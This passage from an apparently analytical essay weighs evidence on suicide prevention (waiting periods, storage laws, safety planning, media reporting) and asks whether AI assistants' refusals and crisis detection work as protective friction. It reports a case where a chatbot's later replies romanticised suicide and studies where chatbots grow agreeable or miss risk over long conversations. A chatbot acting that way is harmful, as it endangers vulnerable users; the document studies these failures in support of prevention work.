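| Suicides by other methods | 1% fewer, not significant | 5% more, borderline |
| All suicides | 2% fewer | 2% more, not significant |

If the right-hand column is correct, people switched methods and the waiting periods saved nobody from suicide. But a model with state trends can count a lasting effect of the law as part of the trend. Another of the paper's checks supports the left-hand column. Gun suicides were flat in the two years before a state adopted a waiting period and 8% lower the year after. Suicides by other methods were no higher after adoption than just before it, though the estimates for single years are imprecise. The suicide finding is plausible but clearly less secure than the homicide finding, which held in every test.

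Later work has not settled the size of the effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) covered all 50 states over about four decades and estimated that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides by 2% (incidence rate ratio 0.98, 95% interval 0.91 to 1.06), with a 71% probability that they reduce them at all. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found a 12% reduction, no switching to other methods, and larger effects for longer waits.

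There are two reasons to doubt the higher figure. First, when states repealed their waiting periods, firearm suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. There is no obvious way repeal could have caused the second increase, so something else was probably changing in those states. Second, the subgroup results seem inconsistent with the overall result. Hadah and colleagues report a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, which they call 37%, so the starting rate must have been about 39. Their overall fall of 0.92, or 12%, implies a starting rate below 8. White people were a majority of the population throughout, so the two rates cannot both be right if they measure the same thing.

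The studies also differ on who benefits most. Hadah and colleagues find the largest reductions at ages 55 and over. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, find that the effect weakens with age and comes mostly from a 6.1% reduction at ages 21 to 34, which they attribute to young adults being more impulsive. The two results can't both support the brief-crisis explanation as each paper suggests, unless older and younger people differ between the datasets.

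Comparing states gives an even larger estimate. An April 2026 study, reported in Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*, found that waiting periods were associated with 13% lower firearm suicide rates. However, states with strict laws tend to have fewer guns to begin with, and RAND (2026), a research organisation, finds that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a 2025 review, excludes such comparisons for this reason.

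ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) describes a county-level study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods led to about 5% fewer firearm suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. The most relevant result for an AI assistant is that the effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state with no waiting period. The delay seems to have worked better where avoiding it meant a long drive, whereas a user refused by one assistant can try another without travelling.

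Waiting periods probably reduce firearm suicides by a few per cent, but their effect on total suicides is less certain. The reduction would be small even if delay works very well, because waiting periods don't affect guns that people already own. The effect could be large among the few people who try to buy a gun during a crisis.

### Storage, attempts and deaths

A waiting period delays everyone who buys a handgun, whereas means-safety counselling asks people to create the delay themselves. Most trials of this counselling measure whether they do. In 2021, Anestis and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 232 members of the Mississippi National Guard who owned firearms. Some discussed how to store their firearms safely, and others discussed an unrelated health topic. The first group reported safer storage over the following months.

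That trial shows that a conversation can change what people say they do with dangerous items, but not that fewer of them attempted suicide. Attempts are so rare, even among people at raised risk, that a trial of a few hundred could not detect a difference. Participants who have been told to store these items carefully may also exaggerate how carefully they do it.

The evidence linking gun storage to suicide deaths comes mainly from comparisons between people. In the study of American soldiers, researchers matched soldiers who had died by suicide with similar soldiers who had not, and relatives reported on those who had died. The odds that a soldier kept a loaded gun at home were about four times as high among those who had died (odds ratio 4.1, 1.9 to 9.1). People who keep a gun loaded may differ in other ways that raise their risk, and some may have loaded it because they were already thinking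 of suicide.

Laws that require adults to store guns away from children are less prone to that problem. *Association between youth-focused firearm laws and youth suicides* covered 63,954 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 20 between 1976 and 2001. Storage laws were associated with an 8.3% lower suicide rate at ages 14 to 17 (rate ratio 0.92, 0.86 to 0.98). Minimum ages for buying or owning a gun showed no significant effect. Storage laws require one person to lock the item away from another, as the carer would with her father's tablets.

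Advising people to lock away their own belongings may be less effective, since they usually keep the key. *The Airman's Edge Project*, which describes a prevention scheme in the US Air Force, cites data suggesting that safe storage protects people at high risk less than it protects others. The scheme's designers therefore recommend safe storage for every gun owner. Giving the item to a trusted friend avoids the problem for as long as the friend keeps it.

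Safety planning has better evidence on behaviour. Barbara Stanley and colleagues tested it in 2018 with 1,640 patients in emergency departments for US veterans. Staff helped patients write a safety plan and telephoned them after they went home. According to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, these patients were about 45% less likely than those receiving usual care to show suicidal behaviour over six months, and roughly twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment. About 3% of them showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% of those receiving usual care.

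*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* (2025) calls this a randomised trial, but Stanley's team compared hospitals that ran the programme with others that did not, so differences between the hospitals could explain part of the result. In 2017 Craig Bryan and colleagues also found a benefit in a small randomised trial, which compared a similar plan with a promise not to attempt suicide among 97 US soldiers. An estimated 5% of those with a plan attempted suicide within six months, against 19% of the others. Only eight people made an attempt, so the difference could easily have been much smaller.

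The 2025 article reports a relative risk of 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) for suicide attempts and deaths combined across studies of adults. Attempts far outnumber deaths, so this is good evidence about attempts but little evidence about deaths alone. The figure matches a 2021 meta-analysis by Chani Nuij and colleagues, which found no effect on suicidal thoughts. If people kept thinking about suicide but acted on it less often, the plans may have worked by coming between the thought and the act, as the theory of delay predicts.

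In a larger trial, eight emergency departments introduced routine screening for suicide risk together with safety planning. The combined number of suicides and suicide-related health-care visits fell by 43%. This outcome again mixes deaths with much more common events, and screening may have contributed by identifying patients whom staff would otherwise have missed. Evidence for young people is more limited. In one randomised trial, a programme that involved families and included safety planning raised attendance at follow-up care from 76% to 92%, which is useful but doesn't show whether suicide attempts fell.

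None of these studies measures the separate effect of the part of the plan that deals with dangerous items. Patients also listed people to call, and in Stanley's study staff phoned to check on them. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a 2026 review, concludes that safety planning appears to work better within a wider programme of care than alone. An assistant that helped someone write a plan but had no further contact with them would be offering the less tested form of safety planning.

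### When friction should work

The studies suggest that friction prevents most deaths when the crisis is short, the person strongly prefers the blocked method, and any alternative is slower to reach or less dangerous. A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that everyone in a group would have died without the obstacle. Let *s* be the share who switch to an alternative at once, *r* the chance that the alternative kills them, and *w* the share of the remaining people whose intent outlasts the delay. If those people then die as they would have done, the share of deaths that still occur is:

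*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *w*

In an invented example, an obstacle delays people who would otherwise have died by suicide. Of these people, 30% switch to another method, which kills half of them, and 40% of the rest are still in crisis when the delay ends and die. The share of deaths that still occur is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43, so the obstacle prevents 57%. If crises are just as short but 90% switch to an equally dangerous method, the share rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and the obstacle prevents only 6%. Delay therefore prevents few deaths, even when crises are brief, if most people can reach an equally dangerous alternative before the crisis passes.

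For people who have planned for weeks, *w* is close to 1 for any short delay. The obstacle then saves lives only if it leads them to use a less dangerous method, or if it lasts long enough for their circumstances or treatment to change.

When an AI assistant refuses a question that a search engine will answer, the situation resembles the case in which 90% of people switch to an alternative. If a man's brother has taken a dangerous item away for a month, that is closer to the case in which fewer people switch, unless the house contains something else he could use.

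## Whether information works like a means

Fences, changes to gas supplies and waiting periods act on objects and places, whereas an assistant supplies words, which are often available elsewhere. This difference is the largest weakness in comparing an assistant to a barrier. The comparison holds only if information about suicide changes what people do and one assistant's refusal changes what information they end up with. Researchers have studied the effect of information for decades, but the effect of a refusal is still almost entirely inferred.

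### Cognitive availability

Florentine and Crane (2010), in *Suicide prevention by limiting access to methods*, distinguished physical access to a method from its cognitive availability, or how readily it comes to mind. Someone can live among dangerous things for years without thinking of them as a way to die. Florentine and Crane argued that the media can make a method more cognitively available by passing on technical information about it, sensationalising it, or portraying it inaccurately in a way that encourages its use.

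A person who asks an assistant a factual question wants technical information. News coverage usually combines such information with drama and a story about someone the reader may identify with, so a harmful effect of news coverage doesn't show that the technical information alone caused the harm.

*Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour*, which analysed a large online survey, suggests that cognitive availability matters more while people are thinking about suicide, and physical access more when they make an attempt. The methods people had considered were often not the ones they used. If this is right, someone who gets an answer from an assistant may still use whatever is within reach, and removing that would do more good than withholding the answer. However, the survey relied on people's own accounts of why they chose a method, and they may not know.

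### Newspapers in Vienna

Suicides on Vienna's subway rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987. A working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines for journalists and, after talks with the group, the newspapers agreed not to report such cases. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed down for five years. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck), which also counts attempts, reports a drop of more than 80% from the first half of that year to the second.

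The agreement made no platform harder to reach, so this is the clearest case in which a change in words alone seems to have changed what people did. But half-yearly counts on one subway are small, and the agreement came at the peak of an unusual rise, when some fall was likely anyway. The fall lasted five years, however, which is harder to explain by chance than a brief dip. The subway figures also can't show whether people died elsewhere instead. A later analysis of national figures found that suicides fell across Austria too, mainly where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers.

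Other countries have since adopted guidelines, but there is less evidence so far that theirs reduced suicides. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries and found that news items became 33% more likely to leave out the method after guidelines appeared. Only three of the studies had counted suicides, too few for a firm conclusion.

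A newspaper also puts suicide in front of thousands of people who did not ask about it, whereas an assistant usually answers one person who did. The Vienna result is therefore a better argument against an assistant bringing up a method unprompted than for refusing to answer a question about one.

### Reports of celebrity deaths

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies that compared suicides before and after news reports, over periods of up to two months:

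| Type of report | What the researchers counted | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
| A celebrity's death, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| Suicide in general, for each additional article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

The 30% rise looks like an effect of information about the method. A rough calculation suggests that such information can't explain most of the 13% rise in the total. If the celebrity's method normally accounts for a fifth of all suicides, a 30% rise in deaths by that method adds

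0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

or 6% to the total, which is less than half of 13%. The method would have to account for more than two-fifths of all suicides to explain the whole rise. The two estimates come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so nobody should lean hard on this comparison. It does fit the reviewers' own view that people may also identify with the celebrity, or come to see suicide as a more acceptable way to cope.

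The 13% figure is less certain than the 30% figure. The pattern of results suggested that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished, and three of the 14 studies were about the same actor. When the reviewers dropped two of those three, the estimate fell to 10%. They saw no sign of missing studies for the 30% figure. None of the studies could prove causation.

The third row is a reason not to treat every mention of suicide as dangerous. It covers all kinds of articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out. The review also excluded studies of methods that had been rare before the media reported them. New information might matter most for those methods, because fewer readers would already have known it.

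### A how-to book

A printed book is more like an assistant than a news report is, because readers seek it out and it gives instructions. An American best-seller published in 1991 recommended particular suicide methods to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993), in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined suicides in New York City in the year after its publication. Suicides by one of the recommended methods rose substantially, but suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

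A national study in the American Journal of Psychiatry found much the same. Between 1990 and 1991, US suicides by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, and suicides by the other rose from 3,143 to 3,314. The study found no change in deaths by any other method or in total suicides. It concluded that the data support, but cannot prove, an influence on which method people chose.

These results look like method substitution in reverse, with information drawing people towards a method rather than a barrier turning them away from one. If everyone who followed the book would otherwise have died by another method, the book changed how people died but not how many. The flat total is weak evidence for this, because the two increases add up to only 274 deaths in a country with about 31,000 suicides a year. The total could change by that much from one year to the next by chance, so the book might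 have caused all 274 deaths without a noticeable rise in the national figure.

The possibility of hidden extra deaths matters because some of the readers might otherwise have survived an attempt. Information that leads a person to a more dangerous method can cause a death even if it never makes anyone suicidal. This is the best reason for an assistant not to give method information to someone at risk.

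### People who looked online

Biddle, Derges and colleagues interviewed 33 people in the UK between 2014 and 2016 for *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes* (2018). Thirteen were young adults from a long-running study of families, and 20 were patients who had come to hospital after self-harm.

How people searched seems to have varied with how strongly they wanted to die. The young adults mostly browsed, typing in broad terms, reading whatever came up and hoping to find others who felt as they did. Some came across information about methods without looking for it. Three-quarters of the patients had searched with a purpose, usually while planning an attempt, and in many cases what they read shaped what they did next. Half had looked up things already around them. Patients also described browsing loosely when they felt less ill, and one young adult, when she was close to acting, had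 searched much as the patients did.

At their worst, most patients avoided help pages, pop-ups and support links. They had decided what to do and saw help as interference that might make them waver. They also relied heavily on encyclopaedias, medical sites and other factual sources, so closing every website that promotes suicide would not have kept them from finding information. A factual answer from an assistant would have suited their purpose well.

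The interviews can't show how many attempts online information causes. Only 20 of the 65 patients clinicians invited took part, all had survived, and the researchers had no comparison group of patients who had stayed offline. Biddle and colleagues cite other figures that give some idea of scale. In a hospital survey, 9% of adults who came in after self-harm said they had used the internet in connection with it. A national inquiry found suicide-related internet use in 26% of suicides among people under 20 and 13% among those aged 20 to 24. These shares include people who were looking for help or company, so information about methods may have played a part in fewer cases. But some users will have hidden their internet use, and the figures predate today's AI assistants.

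*Online harms?* looked at young people in the UK who had died by suicide. Sixty-eight of them, 11% of the boys and 15% of the girls, had searched for information about methods. The records didn't show which method for 35 of them. Of the other 33, 21 died by a method they had looked up and 12 by a different one. People may well look up a method because they have already chosen it, so this close match doesn't show that searching influenced their choice.

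Information can also put people off a method. Some of Biddle and colleagues' patients dropped a method after reading that it was risky or unpleasant. *Understanding the influence of suicide bereavement on the cognitive availability of suicide* reports on interviews with 20 British adults who had lost someone to suicide. Everyone who talked about methods felt deterred from the one the deceased had used, because they feared pain or wanted to spare others. This conflicts with the idea that knowing more about a method always makes people more likely to use it.

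An assistant would still be unwise to describe a method's dangers to try to deter someone. A person put off one method may ask about another, and a few of the Oxford overdose patients said that packet warnings had strengthened their decision. Biddle and colleagues think deterrence deserves careful research and could carry risks.

### Stories about coping

Words can also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to take his own life until others persuade him not to. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) analysed 497 media items. According to the summary in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, suicides tended to fall after reports about people who had considered suicide but got through the crisis.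 *Is the narrative the message?* later found that suicides declined after coping stories, rose after harmful ones and barely changed after reports that were neither.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) pooled trials of such stories in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*. They found that the stories reduced suicidal thoughts among people with some vulnerability, but had too little evidence to say whether the stories made anyone more willing to seek help. Reducing suicidal thoughts is worthwhile, but the trials did not measure attempts, so they don't show whether the stories reduce those too.

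An assistant that withholds a fact can still tell the person how someone else got through a similar night. Biddle and colleagues suggest that such stories might reach people who skip anything labelled as help, but their interviews leave this uncertain. Some web pages looked as if they promoted suicide but urged readers not to go through with it. One young adult found such a page kind, put the phone down and went to sleep, while a patient who had come for facts was only annoyed. An assistant also has no recovery of its own to describe, and somebody else's story may be less persuasive when the assistant passes it on.

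### What an assistant adds to a search engine

If an assistant only repeated what a search engine shows, refusing would delay the user by a few seconds and answering would add little danger. An assistant's answers may add more danger than that, but the reasons to think so come from how assistants and search engines work and how people used older products, not from measured outcomes.

A search engine returns a list of pages, which the user has to open, judge and piece together. The patients in Biddle and colleagues' study put considerable work into this. An assistant can do that work, fit a single answer to the person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions about anything they did not understand. When people had to search for themselves, it took time, and at each step they could become discouraged, get distracted or read something that changed their mind.

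Broad searches also turned up prevention pages, news reports and other people's posts. One patient who had used a forum only for facts told the interviewer, "I just wanted the answer and once I found that, I was off." If assistants answered directly, that kind of visit would become normal. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had the chatbot.

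Conversations also continue over time, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the risk from chatbots builds up over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. Ozcosar, Köse and Kulacaoğlu Öztürk (2026), in *From Digital Companion to Suicide Facilitator*, report one case in which doctors read the messages with the patient's consent. A 27-year-old man with recurrent depression had talked with Google's Gemini for ten days, two weeks before he attempted suicide. Its early replies directed him to hotlines, and later ones romanticised suicide. The case shows that the conversations came before the attempt, but not that they caused it. The replies that worried the doctors encouraged suicide, and a rule against giving out method information would not have caught them.

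For someone who is browsing without a plan, an assistant may be safer than a search engine. The young adults in Biddle and colleagues' study came across methods by accident through search results. An assistant can address the concern behind a vague, unhappy message without mentioning methods, and it can ask what happened that day. It can also include sources of help in the reply itself, where a person is less likely to skip them than in a banner at the top of a page. So the same assistant could lower the risk for ambivalent users and raise it for those who ask a precise question.

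In any case, the two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. The girl in the North Carolina lawsuit, for example, allegedly used AI features inside Google's search engine.

### Where else the person could ask

How much a refusal achieves depends on what the person can turn to next. The efforts in this table are rough judgements, since no measurements of them seem to be available:

| Next place to ask | Added effort | What else the person may meet there |
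|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Seconds to open, longer to sift the results | Help pages, news and harmful material mixed together |
| Forum | Finding one, then reading old posts or waiting for replies | Other people, who may offer support or urge the person on |
| Another assistant | Seconds, plus explaining things again | A second refusal, a crisis referral or an answer |
| Downloadable model on the person's own computer | Considerable the first time, little afterwards | Nobody else, and no company that could notice a crisis |

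The effect of a refusal depends much more on the easiest substitute than on the average one. If a rival assistant will answer, the refusal delays the person by only seconds. If every widely used assistant declines, the person has to go back to sifting through sources, with some chance of meeting a help page or another person on the way. One company's refusal therefore does more when its competitors refuse too, much as waiting periods for handguns seemed to work better in places far from a state without one.

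Downloadable models limit what such a common standard could achieve. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies political censorship in AI models, but part of its analysis applies here. Every copy of a model keeps the restrictions that training has built into its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but not the filters that a company runs on its own service. People can evade both kinds of safeguard, and Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get round.

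Someone thinking of planning a suicide may never use a local model if they have to install software first. Someone who already uses one for work doesn't face that obstacle, and no other company's policy will affect the model's answers. It is unknown how many people in crisis already use a local model.

### Small costs and determined people

Research on political censorship gives a reason to think that an imperfect restriction can still work. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of research that Roberts published in 2018, censors don't need to make information completely inaccessible, because making it harder to get deters many people, even though determined users can find a way round. The usual objection to refusing, that anyone can find the answer elsewhere, wrongly assumes that everyone who can find it will.

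The comparison with censorship only partly holds. Most people who find a political page blocked are only mildly interested in it and have plenty of other things to read. Someone planning to die may care about nothing else, and the hospital patients' persistence suggests that small obstacles would not have stopped many of them. But people in crisis are often exhausted, undecided or drunk, and the crisis may pass within hours, so an obstacle that would not trouble a calm person might be enough to stop them. The young adults who read whatever came up resemble the readers whom small obstacles deter, while the patients at their worst resemble the determined readers.

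A censor also succeeds if most people give up. In suicide prevention, the few who persist may carry most of the danger. Take an invented group of 1,000 people who ask an assistant about a method, and suppose that an answer would lead to a suicide attempt that would not otherwise happen in 1% of the 800 who are browsing and 10% of the 200 who are planning:

| Group | People who ask | Attempts if the assistant answers | Share who give up after a refusal | Attempts the refusal prevents |
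|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 800 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| Planning | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 28 | 58% | 7.6 |

The refusal leads 58% of the people to drop the subject but prevents only 27% of the attempts. Refusing is still worthwhile if it has few downsides. But a company that judged the refusal by how many users dropped the subject would think it more than twice as effective as it was.

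### No measured link to attempts

No known study links the answers people received from an assistant to whether they later attempted suicide. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers. Its evidence on replies to people in crisis came from tests in which researchers sent chatbots invented messages and graded the replies. Such tests show that chatbots often fall short of clinical standards, but they can't show how a poor reply affects a real person, who might ignore it. Diel and colleagues deliberately excluded research on benefits, so their review can't weigh harm against help.

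Researchers know comparatively little about how people with suicidal thoughts use AI, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts and a survey of people who had turned to AI in distress. Their accounts can show what they asked for and how they judged the replies. But people who died can't contribute, and there is no way to tell what the others would have done without the chatbot.

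The case for withholding method information from someone at risk therefore rests on indirect evidence. Deaths by a method rise after reports that name it, a how-to book seems to have changed which methods people used, and some patients say that what they read online influenced an attempt. I think this is enough to justify withholding such information, because the person loses little without it. It doesn't justify refusing to talk about suicide, and it has almost no bearing on wills or farewell letters, which don't contain method information.

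Hospitals could start to fill the gap with little effort. Biddle and colleagues found their patients through an assessment form that asked about suicide-related internet use, and a similar question about assistants would show how often people had consulted one before an attempt. Researchers would then need patients or companies to share records of the conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal.

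## Whether an assistant can tell who is in crisis

A fence prevents jumping from a bridge without anyone having to identify who is in danger, and other people crossing lose little more than part of the view. An assistant that slowed down every request for a will would inconvenience many people to reach a few, so its maker would want it to slow down only for those at risk. That requires recognising them, which clinicians have tried to do for decades with little success.

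### Predicting suicide

Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017). Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome they examined, and it had not improved over that time. Few of the studies looked at several risk factors together, so the researchers hoped machine learning, which can combine thousands of them, would do better.

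*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found the algorithms no more accurate than older questionnaires. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms identified 45% of those who later died by suicide, and only about 6% of the people they labelled high-risk died that way. Some studies of self-harm reported much better results, but they compared known cases with a chosen group of other people, a design that tends to exaggerate accuracy.

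Clinicians' judgement is not much better. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of patients leaving psychiatric hospitals. Clinicians had judged that 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves were not at risk, and about 80% of those they thought were at high risk did not harm themselves.

Predictions fail mainly because suicide is rare, and it is rarer still over short periods. Teismann and colleagues modelled this effect for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, one of the periods of highest risk. A typical risk assessment would produce about 77 false alarms for each correct warning over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. An assistant deciding how to answer a question has to judge risk over the shorter period.

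Even when people report suicidal thoughts, it is hard to predict who will die by suicide. In a meta-analysis described in *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, patients with mood disorders who reported such thoughts were not significantly more likely to die by suicide than those who did not (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.42). Roughly half or more of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody.

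These studies tried to predict deaths, but an assistant has the easier task of noticing that someone is in crisis now. A person who writes that they want to die tonight needs help whether or not they would have survived without it. The failure to predict deaths therefore doesn't show that an assistant can't recognise distress, but it does mean that an assistant can't reliably tell which people asking for help with a will are going to die by suicide.

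### Rare crises and false alarms

Recognising a present crisis is also hard when few users are in one. A detector's sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in crisis. Sensitivity and specificity alone do not determine this value, because it also depends heavily on how common crises are.

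Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests of one ordinary kind, such as for a simple will, and 1,000 come from people in crisis. A detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Now suppose the company applies the same detector only to requests that follow signs of distress, of which there are 10,000, again with 1,000 from people in crisis. All these inputs are invented for illustration:

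| | All requests of one ordinary kind | Only requests that follow signs of distress |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| From people in crisis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In crisis and flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Not in crisis but flagged | 49,950 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.8% | 67% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but one request in a thousand comes from a person in crisis in the first column, and one in ten in the second. To reach 67% without the earlier signs, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 2,200, instead of one in 20. Knowing what the user said before can therefore help far more than reading the request itself slightly better.

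The second column is optimistic, though. It assumes that everyone in crisis has shown some sign of distress, but a person in crisis who only asks for a will template would not be in that group. People in crisis are also harder to distinguish from unhappy people than from contented ones. If specificity fell to 85% among unhappy people who are not in crisis, the detector would wrongly flag 1,350 of them, and the positive predictive value would drop to 40%.

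The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the assistant does after it flags someone. In the first column, it would flag about 55 people who are not in crisis for every one who is. Asking each of them a brief, kind question might be worthwhile, but refusing to help all of them with their wills would not be.

### Tests on invented and real messages

Detectors can do very well on messages written to test them. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a filter from Verily Life Sciences, where most of them work. On 1,800 messages that language models had written, it caught 99.0% of those describing a mental health crisis and wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the others. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages dealt with things like appointments and insurance. Telling these apart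 is much easier than working out whether someone who wants a will is in crisis.

On 794 messages from another company's dataset, the filter still caught 98% of the crises but wrongly flagged 14% of the other messages. That change matters a great deal when crises are rare:

| Share of messages that describe a crisis | Alarms that would be correct, at the first error rate | Alarms that would be correct, at the second error rate |
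|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | about 12% |
| 0.1% | about 11% | under 1% |

Nelson and colleagues projected the 72%, and the other figures follow from their results. They conclude that even the best detectors will raise many false alarms and that people should review the alerts.

Researchers often cannot measure how many alerts a detector would raise in ordinary use because of where they get their test messages. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), for instance, uses posts from Reddit forums about crises and acknowledges this limitation.

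Real conversations are a better guide. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 of them from Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash has a classifier, separate from the model that talks to the user, that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm. An AI judge later reviewed the conversations, and clinicians read those that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three involved self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

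The classifier caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians did not check those, but even if all of them involved a real risk, the classifier found at most 85% of the real cases among the judge's flags. The model's ability to follow the conversation made up for most of what the classifier missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

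Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. Six involved a risk. The judge had flagged all six and five others, a positive predictive value of 55%. This is encouraging for a test on real conversations, but with only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Risk is also more common in conversations with Ash than with a general-purpose assistant, because people come to Ash to talk about their mental health. If only one in 1,000 conversations involved a risk, the same error rate would mean that only about 11% of the judge's flags were correct. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

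### Distress mentioned in passing

Someone who wants help with a task may mention their distress only in passing. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested a situation like this in June and July 2026. A scripted user sends 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook or how to reply to a friend, and includes five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The depression hints, for example, include sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding people. The five hints either all come in the last message or are spread across the conversation. Community mental health support workers helped write the hints and decided how firmly a model should respond.

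| Model | Suggested support, hints together | Suggested support, hints spread out | Met the support workers' standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |
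| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints, but almost never as firmly as the support workers wanted, so the very low figures in the last column are not mainly failures to notice the hints. The columns on suggesting support better indicate whether a model noticed them, and they also show a large drop for four of the six models. The results for the two Claude models suggest that the hints were clear enough for a model to pick up.

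Even so, a model that suggested support had not necessarily combined the hints, because the last message always contained one. Peart and colleagues also scored only the reply to that message, so a model that had raised concern earlier got no credit for it. Another Claude model did the scoring and might have favoured other Claude models, although a researcher independently scored 80 of the replies and agreed with it closely.

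*SuiChat-CN* (2026), which draws on more than 13,000 excerpts from real Chinese group chats, also supports the value of context. Models judged suicide risk less accurately when researchers removed the surrounding dialogue, and high-risk cues emerged only after several turns.

### What simulated crises can show

A longer conversation gives an assistant more evidence about the user, but the assistant's own behaviour may get worse as it goes on. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. One simulated user might be depressed and want the chatbot to agree that things are hopeless. An AI judge scored each reply. Concerning replies tended to build up over several turns, especially with simulated users who showed signs of mania or psychosis.

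In the SIM-VAIL project, the risk that built up was in the chatbot's behaviour. The study did not measure whether the user's danger was increasing or whether the chatbot had recognised it. Newer models were generally safer, apart from xAI's Grok models. A chatbot that responds well to the first sad remark may be agreeing with everything by the eighth, so the results are still a reason to check for risk throughout a conversation.

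Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts and to explicit planning. They ran 960 conversations between simulated users and six products, including the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Some of the chatbots recognised the risk less often at the planning stage, even though planning is more explicit. Character.AI's three personas fully recognised it in 62–88% of conversations at the stage of suicidal thoughts, but in 17–28% at the planning stage. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 100% to 77%, while GPT-5.5's stayed close to 100%.

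Part of this fall may come from how the study defined recognition. A reply counted as full recognition only if it matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed, so a chatbot that noticed the danger but responded too mildly was scored as partly recognising it. Partial recognition became more common as full recognition fell. Liao and colleagues point out that the AI judge may also have been more sensitive to the explicit content at the planning stage.

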